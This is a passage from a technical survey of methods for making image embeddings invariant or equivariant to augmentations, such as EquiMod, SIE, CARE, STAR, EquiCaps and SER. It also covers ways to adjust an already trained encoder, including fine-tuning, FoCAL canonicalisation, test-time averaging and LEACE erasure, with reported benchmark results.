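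The last stage still learns every invariance, and users keep its output. A second change protects the information there. The training code records the parameters of each view's colour jitter, passes them through a small layer and feeds the result to the projection head along with the embedding. In the coloured-shapes example, suppose one view has hue 7 after a shift of 3 and the other has hue 10 after a shift of 6. A head that receives the shifts can subtract them and recover the original hue, 4, from both views. Hue then helps to match the views, so keeping it in the embedding lowers the loss from 4.87 to 4.23 even under unrestricted shifts.

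Zhang and Ma tested this by sorting differences in jitter strength into ten categories and training a probe to identify the category from the embedding. The probe was 65.3% accurate when the head received the parameters and 25.0% accurate when it did not. In principle, undoing the jitter makes the colour shortcut available again, but accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose. Greyscaling may help prevent the shortcut because the head cannot restore colours that have been removed from a view.

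Feeding the parameters to the head alone raised SimSiam's accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 63.9% to 66.4%. The staged losses alone raised it to 66.2%, and the two together raised it to 67.1%. Feeding the parameters to the head therefore provides most of the benefit with almost no extra computation, since it needs only the usual two views. With training on the full ImageNet, the complete method raised SimSiam's accuracy by only 0.2 points on ImageNet itself, but by 2.4 points on flowers, 3.4 on birds and 6.0 on iNaturalist species.

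## Training embeddings to move predictably

Some applications need to predict the embedding of an altered input before that input exists. For example, a robot might compare the views it would get from several camera positions before it moves. This prediction requires the map T′ from the definition of equivariance, which must work on inputs outside the training set. A training method can learn T′ as a separate network, restrict its form, or fix it in advance and train the encoder to follow it.

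### EquiMod, a predictor that receives the parameters

Devillers and Lefort designed EquiMod to extend methods such as SimCLR and BYOL. It attaches a second projection head to the encoder, and each training step encodes the unaltered image along with its two augmented views. Let z be the second head's output for the original, z′ its output for one of the views, and t the parameters of that view's augmentations. A predictor u computes ẑ′ = u(z, t), which should match z′.

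For BYOL on ImageNet, the list t has 18 numbers, which give the position and size of the crop, the four colour-jitter factors and their order, the width of the blur, and whether each optional augmentation took place. A small layer expands the list to 128 numbers. The predictor is a single linear layer followed by batch normalisation, which standardises each entry's average and spread across the batch.

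The loss for one view is

−ln [ e^(cos(z′, ẑ′)/τ) / (e^(cos(z′, z₁)/τ) + … + e^(cos(z′, z_M)/τ)) ],

where z₁ to z_M are the second head's outputs for views of other images. Training adds this to the usual invariance loss on the first head, with equal weight. The encoder therefore has to supply one head with features that survive augmentation and the other with features that track it.

On ImageNet, EquiMod raised SimCLR's accuracy from 71.6% to 72.3% but lowered BYOL's from 74.0% to 73.2% after 1,000 epochs. On CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of SimCLR, BYOL and Barlow Twins by 1.1 to 1.9 points. Some of these gains may come from encoding three images per step instead of two.

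### How a predictor turns into a copy

EquiMod's loss does not distinguish equivariance from invariance. With a temperature of 0.2 and 510 negatives, all with a similarity of 0, the loss is 1.23 both for a perfectly equivariant encoder with a perfect predictor and for an invariant encoder whose predictor returns z unchanged. Invariance is usually easier to learn, so training may well produce an invariant encoder.

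One reason is that EquiMod leaves the image's other view out of the negatives. Devillers and Lefort found that this gave slightly better results, but it also removes a penalty on invariance. With the other view included, the invariant encoder's loss rises to 1.49, because that view is a negative with a similarity of 1, while an equivariant encoder whose two views have a similarity of 0.5 has a loss of 1.26. The expert-routing method described below includes the other view, so its loss does favour embeddings that move.

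Devillers and Lefort used the displacement measures described earlier to check whether EquiMod's predictor was just copying its input. On ImageNet, the displacement was large for colour jitter, moderate for crops and blur, and small for mirroring and greyscaling. On CIFAR-10, it was largest for crops. The predictor was therefore not just copying its input in these experiments, although it did little for mirroring and greyscaling on ImageNet.

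For rotations of three-dimensional objects, the same kind of predictor did collapse: Garrido and colleagues found that it gave the rotation parameters no weight at all. The predictor's form may be partly to blame. A linear layer that receives z and t side by side computes

ẑ′ = Az + Bt + c,

so a given rotation adds the same vector Bt to every embedding. Suppose the views of a car lie around a circle. Turning the car by 30 degrees should move points on opposite sides of the circle in opposite directions, which no single vector can do. Setting B to zero may then be the best that training can find.

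However, a more flexible predictor did not help. When Garrido and colleagues tried a linear predictor and a four-layer network in their own method, a probe recovered rotation with an R² of 0.38 with either, compared with 0.41 for a purely invariant method. The main problem therefore seems to be that the predictor can ignore the parameter.

### SIE, a split embedding and a network that generates the map

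Garrido and colleagues' method, Split Invariant Equivariant (SIE), removes much of that freedom. It divides a 512-number embedding in half and gives each half its own projection head. The first half should be the same for two views of an object. The second should match only after a matrix M(g) has acted on it, where g is the rotation from one view to the other. With z for the heads' outputs, the loss is

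λ₁‖z_inv − z′_inv‖² + λ₂‖M(g) z_equi − z′_equi‖² + R.

R contains VICReg's penalties, which keep every entry varying between inputs and stop entries from repeating each other. The second penalty applies to both halves together, so it also discourages the two halves from encoding the same information.

A small network called a hypernetwork generates the matrix. It receives the rotation as a quaternion, a set of four numbers g₁ to g₄, and outputs

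M(g) = g₁M₁ + g₂M₂ + g₃M₃ + g₄M₄,

where training learns the four matrices. There is deliberately no constant term. If there were one, the network could set it to the identity and the other matrices to zero, and M would copy its input whatever the rotation.

Garrido and colleagues say this design prevents collapse to the identity, but the predictor can still collapse to a scaled identity. If M₁ is the identity and the other three matrices are zero, M(g) multiplies every embedding by g₁, the cosine of half the rotation angle. For a 90-degree turn, the predicted embedding is then the original shrunk to 71% of its length. SIE's squared-distance loss penalises this shrinking, but a loss based on cosine similarity would not, because it ignores length. SIE also has an optional penalty that keeps the predictions spread out, and without it some runs reverted to behaving like an invariant method.

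The near miss could explain the mixed results when Garrido and colleagues gave the new predictor to EquiMod, which uses cosine similarity. The probe's R² for rotation rose from 0.47 to 0.60. But when the predictor was used to find the view of an object in a given pose, it ranked the right view first only 5% of the time, compared with 2% by chance and 30% for SIE.

The split worked well at keeping rotation out of the invariant half. A probe on that half recovered rotation with an R² of 0.23, about what the earlier analysis of this test suggested for guessing. The equivariant half scored 0.73, but it also classified objects with 80.3% accuracy, almost as well as the invariant half's 82.1%. Garrido and colleagues suggest that predicting how an object will look from another side requires knowing what the object is.

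Giving each head half the embedding instead of all of it lowered classification accuracy from 84.1% to 82.9%. But when both heads received the whole embedding, the predictor ranked the right view first only 18% of the time.

### World models and unknown transformations

A larger predictor can handle a harder task. Image World Models (2024) hides parts of one view and trains a transformer to predict the embeddings of the hidden patches in another view. The predictor receives the parameters of the colour changes and blur that separate the two views. In its experiments, the method needed these parameters, sufficiently strong transformations and a predictor with enough capacity. Without all three, the encoder drifted towards invariance. Preventing this collapse therefore depends on the difficulty of the prediction and the capacity of the predictor, whereas SIE tries to rule it out by design.

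seq-JEPA (2025) feeds a transformer a short sequence of views, each paired with the change that leads to the next. The transformer combines them into one summary, from which a predictor works out the embedding of the next view given the next change. The embeddings of single views have to track the changes, while the summary tends to keep what the whole sequence has in common. A single prediction loss can therefore produce an equivariant embedding and an invariant one at different points in the network.

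ContextSSL (2024) lets users choose between invariance and equivariance when they use the encoder. A transformer reads a series of examples, each consisting of an embedding, a transformation and the resulting embedding, and adapts the next embedding to them. Depending on the examples, the same network can be equivariant or invariant to rotation. Each embedding depends on these examples as well as the input, so anyone who stores embeddings also has to store or standardise the examples.

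All three methods use transformation parameters during training, but *Equivariant Representation Learning for Augmentation-based Self-Supervised Learning via Image Reconstruction* (Wang, Krajsek and Scharr, 2024) does not. It keeps SIE's split representation but replaces the predictor with a decoder that reconstructs the second view's pixels from the equivariant halves of both views.

In their comparison, SIE retained less information about rotation when it was trained with several transformations at once. When SIE was trained on ImageNet with rotation alone, a probe recovered rotation with an R² of 0.99. With six kinds of transformation, the R² fell to 0.33, barely above the 0.32 of a purely invariant method, while the reconstruction method scored 0.86. SIE was still better than the reconstruction method for shifts of position, at 0.93 compared with 0.85.

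These scores come from parameter prediction, so they don't show that a usable map exists. The decoder also receives features from the view it has to reconstruct, so it never has to predict that view from the first view and a parameter. Reconstruction is a promising way to keep information about unlabelled transformations, but a robot could not use this decoder to predict a view it has not seen.

### CARE, rotations of the embedding space

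CARE, introduced in *Structuring Representation Geometry with Rotationally Equivariant Contrastive Learning*, has no predictor to collapse. It applies the same augmentation a to two different images, x and y, and requires the angle between their embeddings to stay the same. For embeddings of length 1, the loss is the average of

[E(a(x))·E(a(y)) − E(x)·E(y)]²

over augmentations and pairs of images. If the hues of the coloured shapes lie evenly around a circle, red and green are 120 degrees apart. A shift of 4 turns them into green and blue, which are also 120 degrees apart, so the loss is zero.

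The paper proves that if the loss is zero, then for almost every augmentation a there is a single orthogonal matrix R_a (a rotation or reflection of the embedding space) such that E(a(x)) = R_a E(x) for almost every image x. This follows because zero loss means that the angles between embeddings match before and after augmentation, and if two sets of points have the same angles between every pair, one set is a rotated or mirrored copy of the other. When one augmentation follows another, the matrix for the pair is the product of their two matrices, a property that a learned nonlinear predictor does not guarantee.

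CARE only requires applying the same augmentation to several images, without knowing the augmentation's parameters. The training code divides each batch into 4 to 16 groups and draws new augmentations for each group. It also augments both sides of the comparison, matching the angles under one augmentation to those under another. But training never produces R_a explicitly, so anyone who wants to use the map for a particular augmentation has to fit it afterwards from pairs of embeddings, as in the rotation test described earlier.

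An invariant embedding also satisfies the angle loss, as does giving every image the same embedding. InfoNCE's uniformity term prevents the latter. Training with only the uniformity term and the angle loss gave useful features, but they classified images less well than those from ordinary contrastive training. CARE therefore keeps the whole InfoNCE loss and adds the angle loss with a weight between 0.001 and 0.01, so it still pushes towards invariance and relies on the remaining movement being regular. The paper compared the regularity of the movement with its size and found CARE's embeddings considerably more regular than SimCLR's. CARE's embeddings were also less invariant, so they did not become more regular by moving less.

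Perfect orthogonal equivariance to some augmentations would remove information from the embedding. Greyscaling, for example, turns a red circle and a green circle of equal brightness into the same grey circle. An orthogonal map, such as a rotation, cannot send two different points to the same place, so the two coloured circles must already have had the same embedding, which means the encoder has discarded hue. Cropping raises the same problem, because crops from two different photographs may both show plain sky. SIE's form of map does not have this limit, because a general linear map can merge points. CARE's augmentations include both greyscaling and cropping, so its loss can approach zero only if the encoder discards whatever they destroy.

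The evidence on whether CARE improves accuracy is mixed. The CARE paper reports consistent improvements over SimCLR on four datasets. When Jeon and colleagues retrained both methods on ImageNet-100, CARE scored 80.4% and SimCLR 83.4%. On eleven other datasets, CARE averaged 57.5% and SimCLR 68.4%. After training on STL-10, CARE did worse than SimCLR on STL-10 but better on the other datasets, where it averaged 48.7% compared with 45.6%. The two groups used different batch sizes and training lengths, and CARE may be sensitive to such choices.

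### Expert routing

Jeon and colleagues' method, Soft Task-Aware Routing (STAR), keeps an EquiMod-style predictor and changes the heads before it. Separate heads for invariance and equivariance learn overlapping features because both tasks can depend on the same information. In a photograph of the Moon, for example, the same patch of ground can look like a crater or a dome, and telling which it is requires knowing where the light comes from.

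STAR also has a fuller version, with 8 or 16 heads, called experts, instead of the one shared head described earlier, and two small networks called routers. For each image, one router sets how much each expert contributes to the invariant output, and the other does the same for the equivariant output. In a version with eight experts, five served mainly the invariant task, two mainly the equivariant task, and one both about equally.

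| Method | Eleven datasets, after ImageNet-100 | Eleven datasets, after STL-10 | Parameter error | Predicted embedding, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 68.4% | 45.6% | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| AugSelf | 69.2% | 48.9% | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| EquiMod | 69.7% | 49.5% | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| CARE | 57.5% | 48.7% | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| STAR, shared head | 70.9% | 51.5% | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| STAR, routed experts | 71.2% | 53.1% | 0.27 | 0.98 |

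The last two columns give the results of the parameter-prediction and embedding-prediction tests on encoders trained on STL-10. STAR leads on both, but the cosine column has no copy baseline. CARE has a high cosine but also a fairly high parameter error, as expected if its embeddings barely move. STAR's low parameter error makes its high cosine more convincing.

Most of the improvement after training on ImageNet-100 comes from the shared head, and the routers add only 0.3 points. STAR's predictor adds a correction to the original embedding, so it can easily copy that embedding by outputting a correction of zero. This makes the negative from the image's other view an important part of the design.

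### Capsules with a fixed map

Konstantinou and colleagues remove the learned predictor in EquiCaps. Their projection head consists of capsules, small groups of units that each represent a possible part or object. Each capsule outputs a probability that its part or object is present and a 4 × 4 matrix for its pose. The known rotation between two views can also be written as a 4 × 4 matrix G. If P is a capsule's pose matrix for the first view, training requires PG to match the capsule's pose matrix for the second view, after scaling both to a standard length. Training also requires the probabilities to agree between the views.

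Since G is fixed, no network can learn to ignore it. An invariant solution is still possible in principle. A rotation matrix padded to 4 × 4 leaves the fourth column of P unchanged, so the encoder could encode all its information there and set the other three columns to zero. EquiCaps includes VICReg's penalty on entries that vary too little, which should prevent this.

The table gives results on 3DIEBench, the dataset of rotated 3D objects. Every method used a ResNet-18. CapsIE combines capsules with SIE's learned predictor. The last column is the share of trials in which the predicted embedding was closest to the correct view.

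| Method | Object class | Rotation (R²) | Correct view ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 86.7% | 0.52 | |
| SimCLR with AugSelf | 87.4% | 0.75 | |
| EquiMod | 87.4% | 0.50 | 2% |
| SIE | 82.9% | 0.73 | 30% |
| CapsIE | 79.1% | 0.74 | 36% |
| EquiCaps | 83.2% | 0.78 | 48% |
| Supervised, one network per task | 86.5% | 0.77 | |

AugSelf, which predicts the parameter from two embeddings, is the best choice here for someone who needs only class and pose. It classifies objects better than SIE and EquiCaps and recovers rotation about as well. But it has no map, so it cannot do the last task. EquiCaps has the best map, but it misses the correct view in more than half the trials.

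The methods differ more when objects are moved as well as rotated. On 3DIEBench-T, after training on both kinds of change, SIE ranked the correct view first 5% of the time, compared with 41% for EquiCaps. AugSelf again kept about as much information about the changes as EquiCaps, with an R² of 0.69 for rotation and 0.64 for position, compared with 0.71 and 0.62 for EquiCaps. A fixed map therefore seems to work better than SIE's learned one for combined movements, at least for rigid objects in computer-generated scenes. But it needs a transformation that can be written as a matrix, so there is no obvious way to apply it to blur or JPEG compression.

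### Soft Equivariance Regularization

Soft Equivariance Regularization (SER), which Lee, Kim and colleagues published in March 2026, also uses a fixed map but applies it much earlier in the network. In the early layers of a vision transformer, the grid of patch vectors, or tokens, still has the layout of the image, so rotating the image by 90 degrees should just rearrange the tokens. The final summary vector has no such layout, and nobody knows in advance how a rotation should change it.

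A training step works as follows for a ViT-S/16, a small transformer with 12 layers and patches 16 pixels wide:

1. Split the batch in two. The larger part gets the usual augmentations. The smaller part gets random quarter turns, mirroring and rescaling instead of crops, along with the usual colour changes and blur.
2. Pass two views of each image in the smaller part through the first three layers.
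3. Work out the geometric change from the first view to the second, and apply it to the first view's grid of tokens. Turns and mirroring reorder the tokens, and rescaling resamples the grid.
4. Compare the two grids patch by patch with a contrastive loss. The match for a token is the token at the same place in the other grid, and the negatives are tokens from other images.
5. Pass every image through the remaining layers, and add the usual invariance loss on the final output.

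The summary token joins only after the third layer so that it does not interfere with the grid. The batch has to be split because a crop has no inverse. If two views show different parts of a photograph, rearranging one grid cannot produce the other.

Lee and colleagues trained all the methods below for 100 epochs on ImageNet, adding each one to MoCo-v3. More views usually mean higher accuracy, so only rows with the same views are comparable. STL learns a code for each transformation from pairs of images, and E-SSL predicts quarter turns.

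| Views per image | Method | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | MoCo-v3 | 68.44% |
| 2 | AugSelf | 67.55% |
| 2 | STL | 65.49% |
| 2 | SER | 69.28% |
| 3 | EquiMod | 68.95% |
| 2 large and 4 small | E-SSL | 70.60% |
| 2 large and 4 small | SER | 71.56% |

With two views, SER is the only addition that improves MoCo-v3, by 0.84 points. Adding the four small views to SER gains another 2.28 points. Earlier comparisons that ignored the number of views could therefore have credited equivariance with gains that came from extra views.

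SER also raised accuracy on damaged photographs from 39.5% to 40.6%, and on photographs with small movements and other disturbances from 63.9% to 65.1%. With the encoder frozen, average precision for object detection rose from 22.5 to 24.2, which fits the idea that detection needs information about position. The gain on ImageNet was smaller for DINO (0.26 points) and Barlow Twins (0.68 points).

A control run kept SER's changes to the batch and augmentations but set the equivariance loss weight to zero. It scored 68.82%, so these changes account for 0.38 of the 0.84 points and the loss for the remaining 0.46. Three runs of each version varied by less than 0.1 points, so the difference is probably real.

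The gain is also fragile. Accuracy was highest when 1% of the batch, or about 20 of 2,048 images, received the modified augmentations. At 2%, it fell to 68.30%, slightly below plain MoCo-v3. Rescaling mattered more than rotation. Accuracy was still 69.12% without quarter turns and mirroring, but it was 68.67%, below the control, without quarter turns and rescaling.

### The effect of the layer

Lee and colleagues then moved the equivariance loss to deeper layers. The rotation score below is the cosine similarity between the original image's final token grid, rotated by a known amount, and the rotated image's final token grid.

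| Where the equivariance loss applies | ImageNet accuracy | Rotation score |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (MoCo-v3) | 68.44% | 0.804 |
| Layer 3 | 69.28% | 0.840 |
| Layer 9 | 68.72% | 0.888 |
| Layer 12 | 68.18% | 0.924 |

Applying the equivariance loss at layer 3 gives both higher accuracy and a higher rotation score than MoCo-v3. Moving the loss to each later layer tested raises the rotation score and lowers accuracy. The trade-off between invariance and equivariance therefore depends on the layers at which training imposes them. This is probably because both losses act on nearly the same features at layer 12, whereas a loss at layer 3 leaves the network nine more layers to turn rotation-equivariant features into invariant ones.

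The rotation score needs careful interpretation because it has no baseline. If every patch of an image had the same vector, rotating the grid would change nothing and the score would be 1. Lee and colleagues argue that SER's loss discourages this by using negatives from other locations, but in their formula all the negatives come from other images, so the loss doesn't rule it out. Some of the rise at layer 12 could therefore come from patches becoming more alike. Comparing each token with tokens elsewhere in the same image would show whether it does.

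With SER at layer 3, information about rotation lasts to the end of the network. A probe on the final layer identified quarter turns with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 68.7% for AugSelf. For mirroring, the probe on SER's final layer was 76.0% accurate, down from 96.6% at layer 9. An application that must distinguish left from right would do better with features from layer 9.

Moving the loss from layer 12 to layer 3 also helped other methods, raising EquiMod's ImageNet accuracy from 68.95% to 69.51% and AugSelf's from 67.55% to 68.23%. This is good evidence that the benefit isn't specific to SER's fixed map. Even with the loss at layer 3, however, AugSelf scored slightly below plain MoCo-v3.

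The improvements from these methods are small, and they were measured on small networks. SER's main results come from a small transformer trained for 100 epochs on ImageNet, and the 3DIEBench results come from a ResNet-18. Moutakanni and colleagues found that accuracy depended much less on augmentations when they trained DINOv2 on larger datasets, so a half-point gain on ImageNet may disappear at that scale. The ability to predict a new embedding is a stronger reason to use these methods, but SER's known map applies to a grid of tokens in the middle of the network. Predicting how the final embedding moves would still require learning a map and testing whether it predicts better than an unchanged copy of the original embedding.

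## Adjusting an encoder that is already trained

Someone who finds a problem in a downloaded encoder usually lacks the resources to retrain it, but other remedies require less compute. The right one depends on whether the embedding changes with something the task should ignore or lacks information the task needs.

Missing information is harder to fix, because no added layer or larger probe can recover what the encoder has discarded. The information has to come from an earlier layer, another encoder or the input itself.

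Training a linear and a nonlinear probe to predict a wanted factor can show whether the representation is missing it. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, the representation contains the factor and the task needs a larger probe. If both probes stay near chance with plenty of training data, the factor is probably gone.

A probe may detect an unwanted factor that does no harm. Ramos and colleagues, for example, could predict JPEG settings from embeddings that compression barely changes. The neg-same test, or accuracy on altered inputs, shows whether the factor does harm. If the application trains its own probe, the first thing to try is adding altered copies to the probe's training data, since a probe can learn to give no weight to an irrelevant direction. This doesn't help nearest-neighbour search or zero-shot classification, which use the whole embedding.

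### Fine-tuning on altered copies

Liu and colleagues reduced CLIP's sensitivity to JPEG compression by continuing its training with a new loss. If E is the old encoder, E′ the new one and T a random compression, the loss is

−average of cos(E′(x), E′(T(x))) − λ · average of cos(E(x), E′(x)).

One term of the fine-tuning loss pulls the embeddings of an image and its compressed copy together. The other keeps the embedding of the uncompressed image close to its value before fine-tuning. CLIP ViT-L/14 was fine-tuned with this loss for 50 epochs on 20,000 ImageNet photographs, without labels, using compression qualities from 30 to 70.

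| λ | DivergenceRadius under JPEG | Zero-shot accuracy, uncompressed |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.08 | 68.4% |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 66.6% |
| 1 | 0.06 | 68.0% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 68.3% |

With λ at 0, accuracy fell almost to chance (0.1%). The encoder may have collapsed, since giving every image the same embedding minimises the first term. Or it may have drifted out of alignment with CLIP's text encoder, which stayed the same. Even rotating all the image embeddings together, which preserves the distances between them, would ruin zero-shot classification. Measuring the random-pair baseline again would distinguish the two explanations.

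With λ at 1, the radius fell by roughly 30% and accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much fine-tuning improves accuracy on compressed photographs, which was 3.3 points below normal beforehand. Liu and colleagues don't report that accuracy for the fine-tuned model, so anyone who copies the method should measure it first.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) gives broader evidence by testing a method called SPECTRA on seven encoders of microscope images of tissue. The training data show the same tissue under many combinations of scanner and stain. For each small image, the match is the same spot under a second combination, and the negatives are 899 other spots under that second combination. Recognising the scanner or stain therefore doesn't help the encoder find the match. The negatives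 also discourage collapse, so the loss has no term that ties the encoder to its old embeddings. Training changes only small added matrices, which amount to less than 5% of the encoder's parameters.

The main score is calculated from two kinds of nearest neighbour: those of the same class from another hospital, and those of another class from the same hospital. It is the share that belongs to the first kind. The score rose for all seven encoders, from 0.47 to 0.84 for the weakest and from 0.86 to 0.91 for the strongest, while average nearest-neighbour accuracy changed by at most 0.005. These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers used the same score to decide when to stop training. But retrieval of matching tissue also improved for scanners and stains left out of training. The main harm was that calibration, the agreement between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy,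 got worse for several encoders.

Fine-tuning also makes stored embeddings obsolete, and training for invariance can distort the distances between images, as it did in *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance*. For search or clustering, it is worth comparing old and new distances on unaltered images as well as rerunning the invariance test.

### Bringing inputs to a standard form

Canonicalisation undoes an alteration to the input before encoding and leaves the encoder unchanged. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) present a version that needs no training, called FoCAL, in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*. FoCAL makes several transformed copies of the input, scores how typical each one looks, and passes the most typical to the encoder.

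The score can combine two parts. One uses CLIP's similarities between the image and a list of class names, and favours copies whose best match is well above the average. The other adds noise to the copy and measures how well Stable Diffusion, an image generator, can predict that noise, which is easier for typical images. FoCAL tries eight angles for rotation. Colour has too many settings to try them all, so FoCAL uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next setting.

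If a photograph and its rotated copy produce the same eight candidates, FoCAL picks the same one for both, so the result is exactly invariant. The result can still be wrong, because the search may turn an upright photograph on its side. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for upright photographs and for photographs rotated at random to one of eight angles.

| Classifier | Upright, unchanged | Upright, with FoCAL | Rotated, unchanged | Rotated, with FoCAL |
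|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 77.1% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 73.9% |
| ViT | 79.4% | 72.7% | 58.8% | 71.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 64.4% | 49.0% | 62.4% |

Suppose a photo archive uses CLIP, and a share p of its scans arrive at random angles. FoCAL costs 1.9 points on the upright scans and gains 6.9 on the others, so it breaks even when

1.9(1 − p) = 6.9p,

or p = 22%. If 10% of the scans are rotated, overall accuracy falls from 76.1% to 75.1%. If half are, it rises from 72.1% to 74.6%. The break-even share is 35% for the ViT and 40% for the ResNet-50.

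A detector for rotated images could lower the break-even share. In a preliminary test, Singhal and colleagues distinguished upright from rotated images with 95% accuracy by comparing each image's score with the scores of two copies, one rotated 90 degrees in each direction. If the archive ran FoCAL only on scans that this detector flagged, and the detector's mistakes were unrelated to FoCAL's, the break-even share would drop to between 1% and 2%. The archive should check that assumption, because unusual photographs may well confuse both.

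For other changes, the gains can be larger, but so can the drawbacks. FoCAL raised CLIP's accuracy on colour-shifted images by 9.9 points on average. For changes of viewpoint, it used a generator that builds a three-dimensional model from one picture. On computer-rendered objects, accuracy rose from 12% to 62% at the hardest viewpoints but fell somewhat at the easiest.

| Search | Candidates | Time per image |
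|---|---|---|
| Rotation, CLIP score only | 8 | 0.5 seconds |
| Colour, CLIP score only | 35 | 5.2 seconds |
| Viewpoint, both scores | 61 | 13.3 seconds |

Eight rotations take about 8 times the computation of plain CLIP, or 56 times if the score includes five steps of Stable Diffusion.

The tests to rerun on the whole pipeline are accuracy on unaltered inputs and the invariance test. Canonicalisation also hides the original orientation or colour from the encoder. Saving the transformation that FoCAL chose keeps an estimate of that information, though a rough one for colour. On a test of colour correction, FoCAL's median error was 6.4 degrees, compared with 1.3 for a specialised method, because typical lighting isn't always neutral.

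### Averaging over transformed copies

A simpler method is to encode several transformed copies of an image and average their embeddings. If the copies are the image in all four quarter-turn orientations, the average is exactly invariant to quarter turns, because turning the image only reorders the copies. With random crops or colour changes, the invariance is approximate.

Averaging embeddings can help even when the input is unaltered. *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020) reports that averaged embeddings can outperform those of untransformed images with the same encoder and linear classifier. *Mean Embeddings with Test-Time Data Augmentation for Ensembling of Representations* (2021) suggests that a single embedding may lie close to an unstable boundary between classes, and that averaging moves it away from that boundary.

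*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) shows that, with a convex loss, averaging a model's predictions over transformed copies of an input doesn't increase its expected error, because the loss of the average prediction is never more than the average loss of the separate predictions. But this compares the average with a typical copy, so averaging can still do worse than using the best copy. For example, if most photographs are upright, including sideways copies can make predictions worse.

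Singhal and colleagues compared the two methods on rotated CIFAR-10 photographs, where CLIP scored 65.4% on its own, 82.8% with averaging over rotated copies and 93.7% with FoCAL. For changes in viewpoint, combining the methods by averaging the ten most typical views scored 84.5%, compared with 79.5% for the single most typical view and 76.4% for averaging ten random views.

Averaging over rotations suits images that have no natural way up, such as tissue slides. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026) tested this on 16 models, using the eight combinations of quarter turns and mirroring. The paper separates changed predictions into corrections and corruptions, which is worth copying because a small net gain can hide many new errors. For models that gained little, averaging changed few predictions. Models with less certain predictions tended to gain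 more, though this relation was weak on one dataset with varied staining.

Averaging the embeddings of transformed copies takes one pass through the encoder per copy, and it can remove information about whatever varies between the copies. If an encoder places hues evenly around a circle, averaging over all hue shifts gives the circle's centre, and no probe can recover the hue from it. The averaged embeddings should therefore be probed for every factor that the task needs.

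### Removing linear directions

If an alteration pushes every embedding the same way, one can remove that direction. *LEACE* (2023) gives the smallest change that does this, measured by average squared distance. For an embedding z with average μ, it computes

r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − μ).

The matrix W whitens the embeddings, P keeps only the directions correlated with the parameter, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula then subtracts the result from z. For a parameter with a single value, such as JPEG quality, this removes one direction. Fitting the formula requires only averages and covariances from a sample of altered inputs with known parameters.

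Afterwards, no linear regression fitted by least squares can predict the parameter better than a constant guess, at least on the data used for fitting. For categories such as camera brands, the same is true of linear classifiers, because every category then has the same average embedding.

LEACE suits JPEG compression because compression seems to shift most photographs' embeddings in a similar direction. It would do little for random hue shifts, which move the embeddings of red and green objects in different directions, so the average movement may be close to zero. One can instead erase the image's hue itself, using its sine and cosine as two parameters.

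Nonlinear traces of an attribute can survive LEACE. Suppose one entry of the embedding is always 0 for heavily compressed photographs, and is −1 or 1 equally often for the rest. Both groups average 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but a probe that squares the entry can separate them perfectly. He, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that such traces are common. They erased attributes of faces from the embeddings of CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and a masked autoencoder, and scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one. On new images, linear probes scored 0.54 to 0.55, close to the 0.5 of guessing, but small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90.

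*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the embedding, unless we know in detail how the data were generated. The test should therefore be rerun with a nonlinear probe on new inputs. A linear probe on the fitting data is uninformative because the formula guarantees that it will fail.

Erasing one factor can also damage information about a correlated factor. He et al. erased the presence of a chest tube from X-ray embeddings. Doctors use these tubes to treat collapsed lungs, and 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the images without one. After erasure, the AUROC for detecting collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731 with a linear probe, but only from 0.918 to 0.897 with a nonlinear probe. A modified version of LEACE, which removes only the differences among images with the same diagnosis, kept the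 linear probe's AUROC at 0.865.

When the transformation is simulated, choosing its parameter at random for each input can mostly avoid this harm, because the parameter is then uncorrelated with the content. Real differences between cameras or hospitals can't be randomized this way. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tried ComBat, which shifts and rescales embeddings to remove differences between hospitals. A score that combines accuracy and robustness fell in 34 of 48 set-ups, and the average change across all 48 was a drop of 0.63 points.

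Stojnić and colleagues trained a linear layer to remove these traces. A classifier learns to predict the JPEG setting from the layer's output, while the layer learns to make those predictions as uncertain as possible. Two more loss terms keep the output close to the original embedding and push apart images that share a setting. Training used only JPEG settings, but the layer also weakened other traces. Accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs stayed the same or rose slightly. On drawings, sketches and damaged photographs, the layer helped the most sensitive encoders most and sometimes hurt DINOv2. It is better not to add the layer to an encoder that already passes the neg-same test.

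### Recovering missing information

An encoder's earlier layers are worth probing before looking for another encoder, because they often keep information that the last layer has lost. Examples include information about mirroring in Lee and colleagues' network trained with SER, and the information that most encoders need for mental rotation.

One can train the same probe on each layer and plot its accuracy. With CLIP, one can start with the vector just before the final projection into the space shared with text. For position or orientation, one should also train the probe on the grid of patch vectors, since averaging them may have destroyed the information. If an earlier layer encodes the missing factor, concatenating its output with the final embedding keeps the benefits of both.

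The earlier layer may also bring back traces that the later ones had removed, such as JPEG settings, so the invariance test has to run again on the joined vector. If both parts have length 1 and the added part has weight w, the joined vector's cosine similarity under an alteration is

(c₁ + w²c₂) / (1 + w²),

where c₁ and c₂ are the similarities of the two parts. With c₁ = 0.95 and c₂ = 0.60, equal weights give 0.78, and halving the weight of the added part gives 0.88. For nearest-neighbour search, a small weight may therefore add the missing factor without making the whole vector too sensitive.

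If no layer contains the factor, the remaining option is to get it from a second source. It is worth testing a second encoder by itself before combining the two, since Ericsson and Gouk's Appearance model alone was better at finding facial landmarks on 300W than all three of their encoders joined. For a simple property, the second source can be a calculation instead of a network. A paint sorter, for example, can compute the average hue from the pixels and append its sine and cosine to the embedding.

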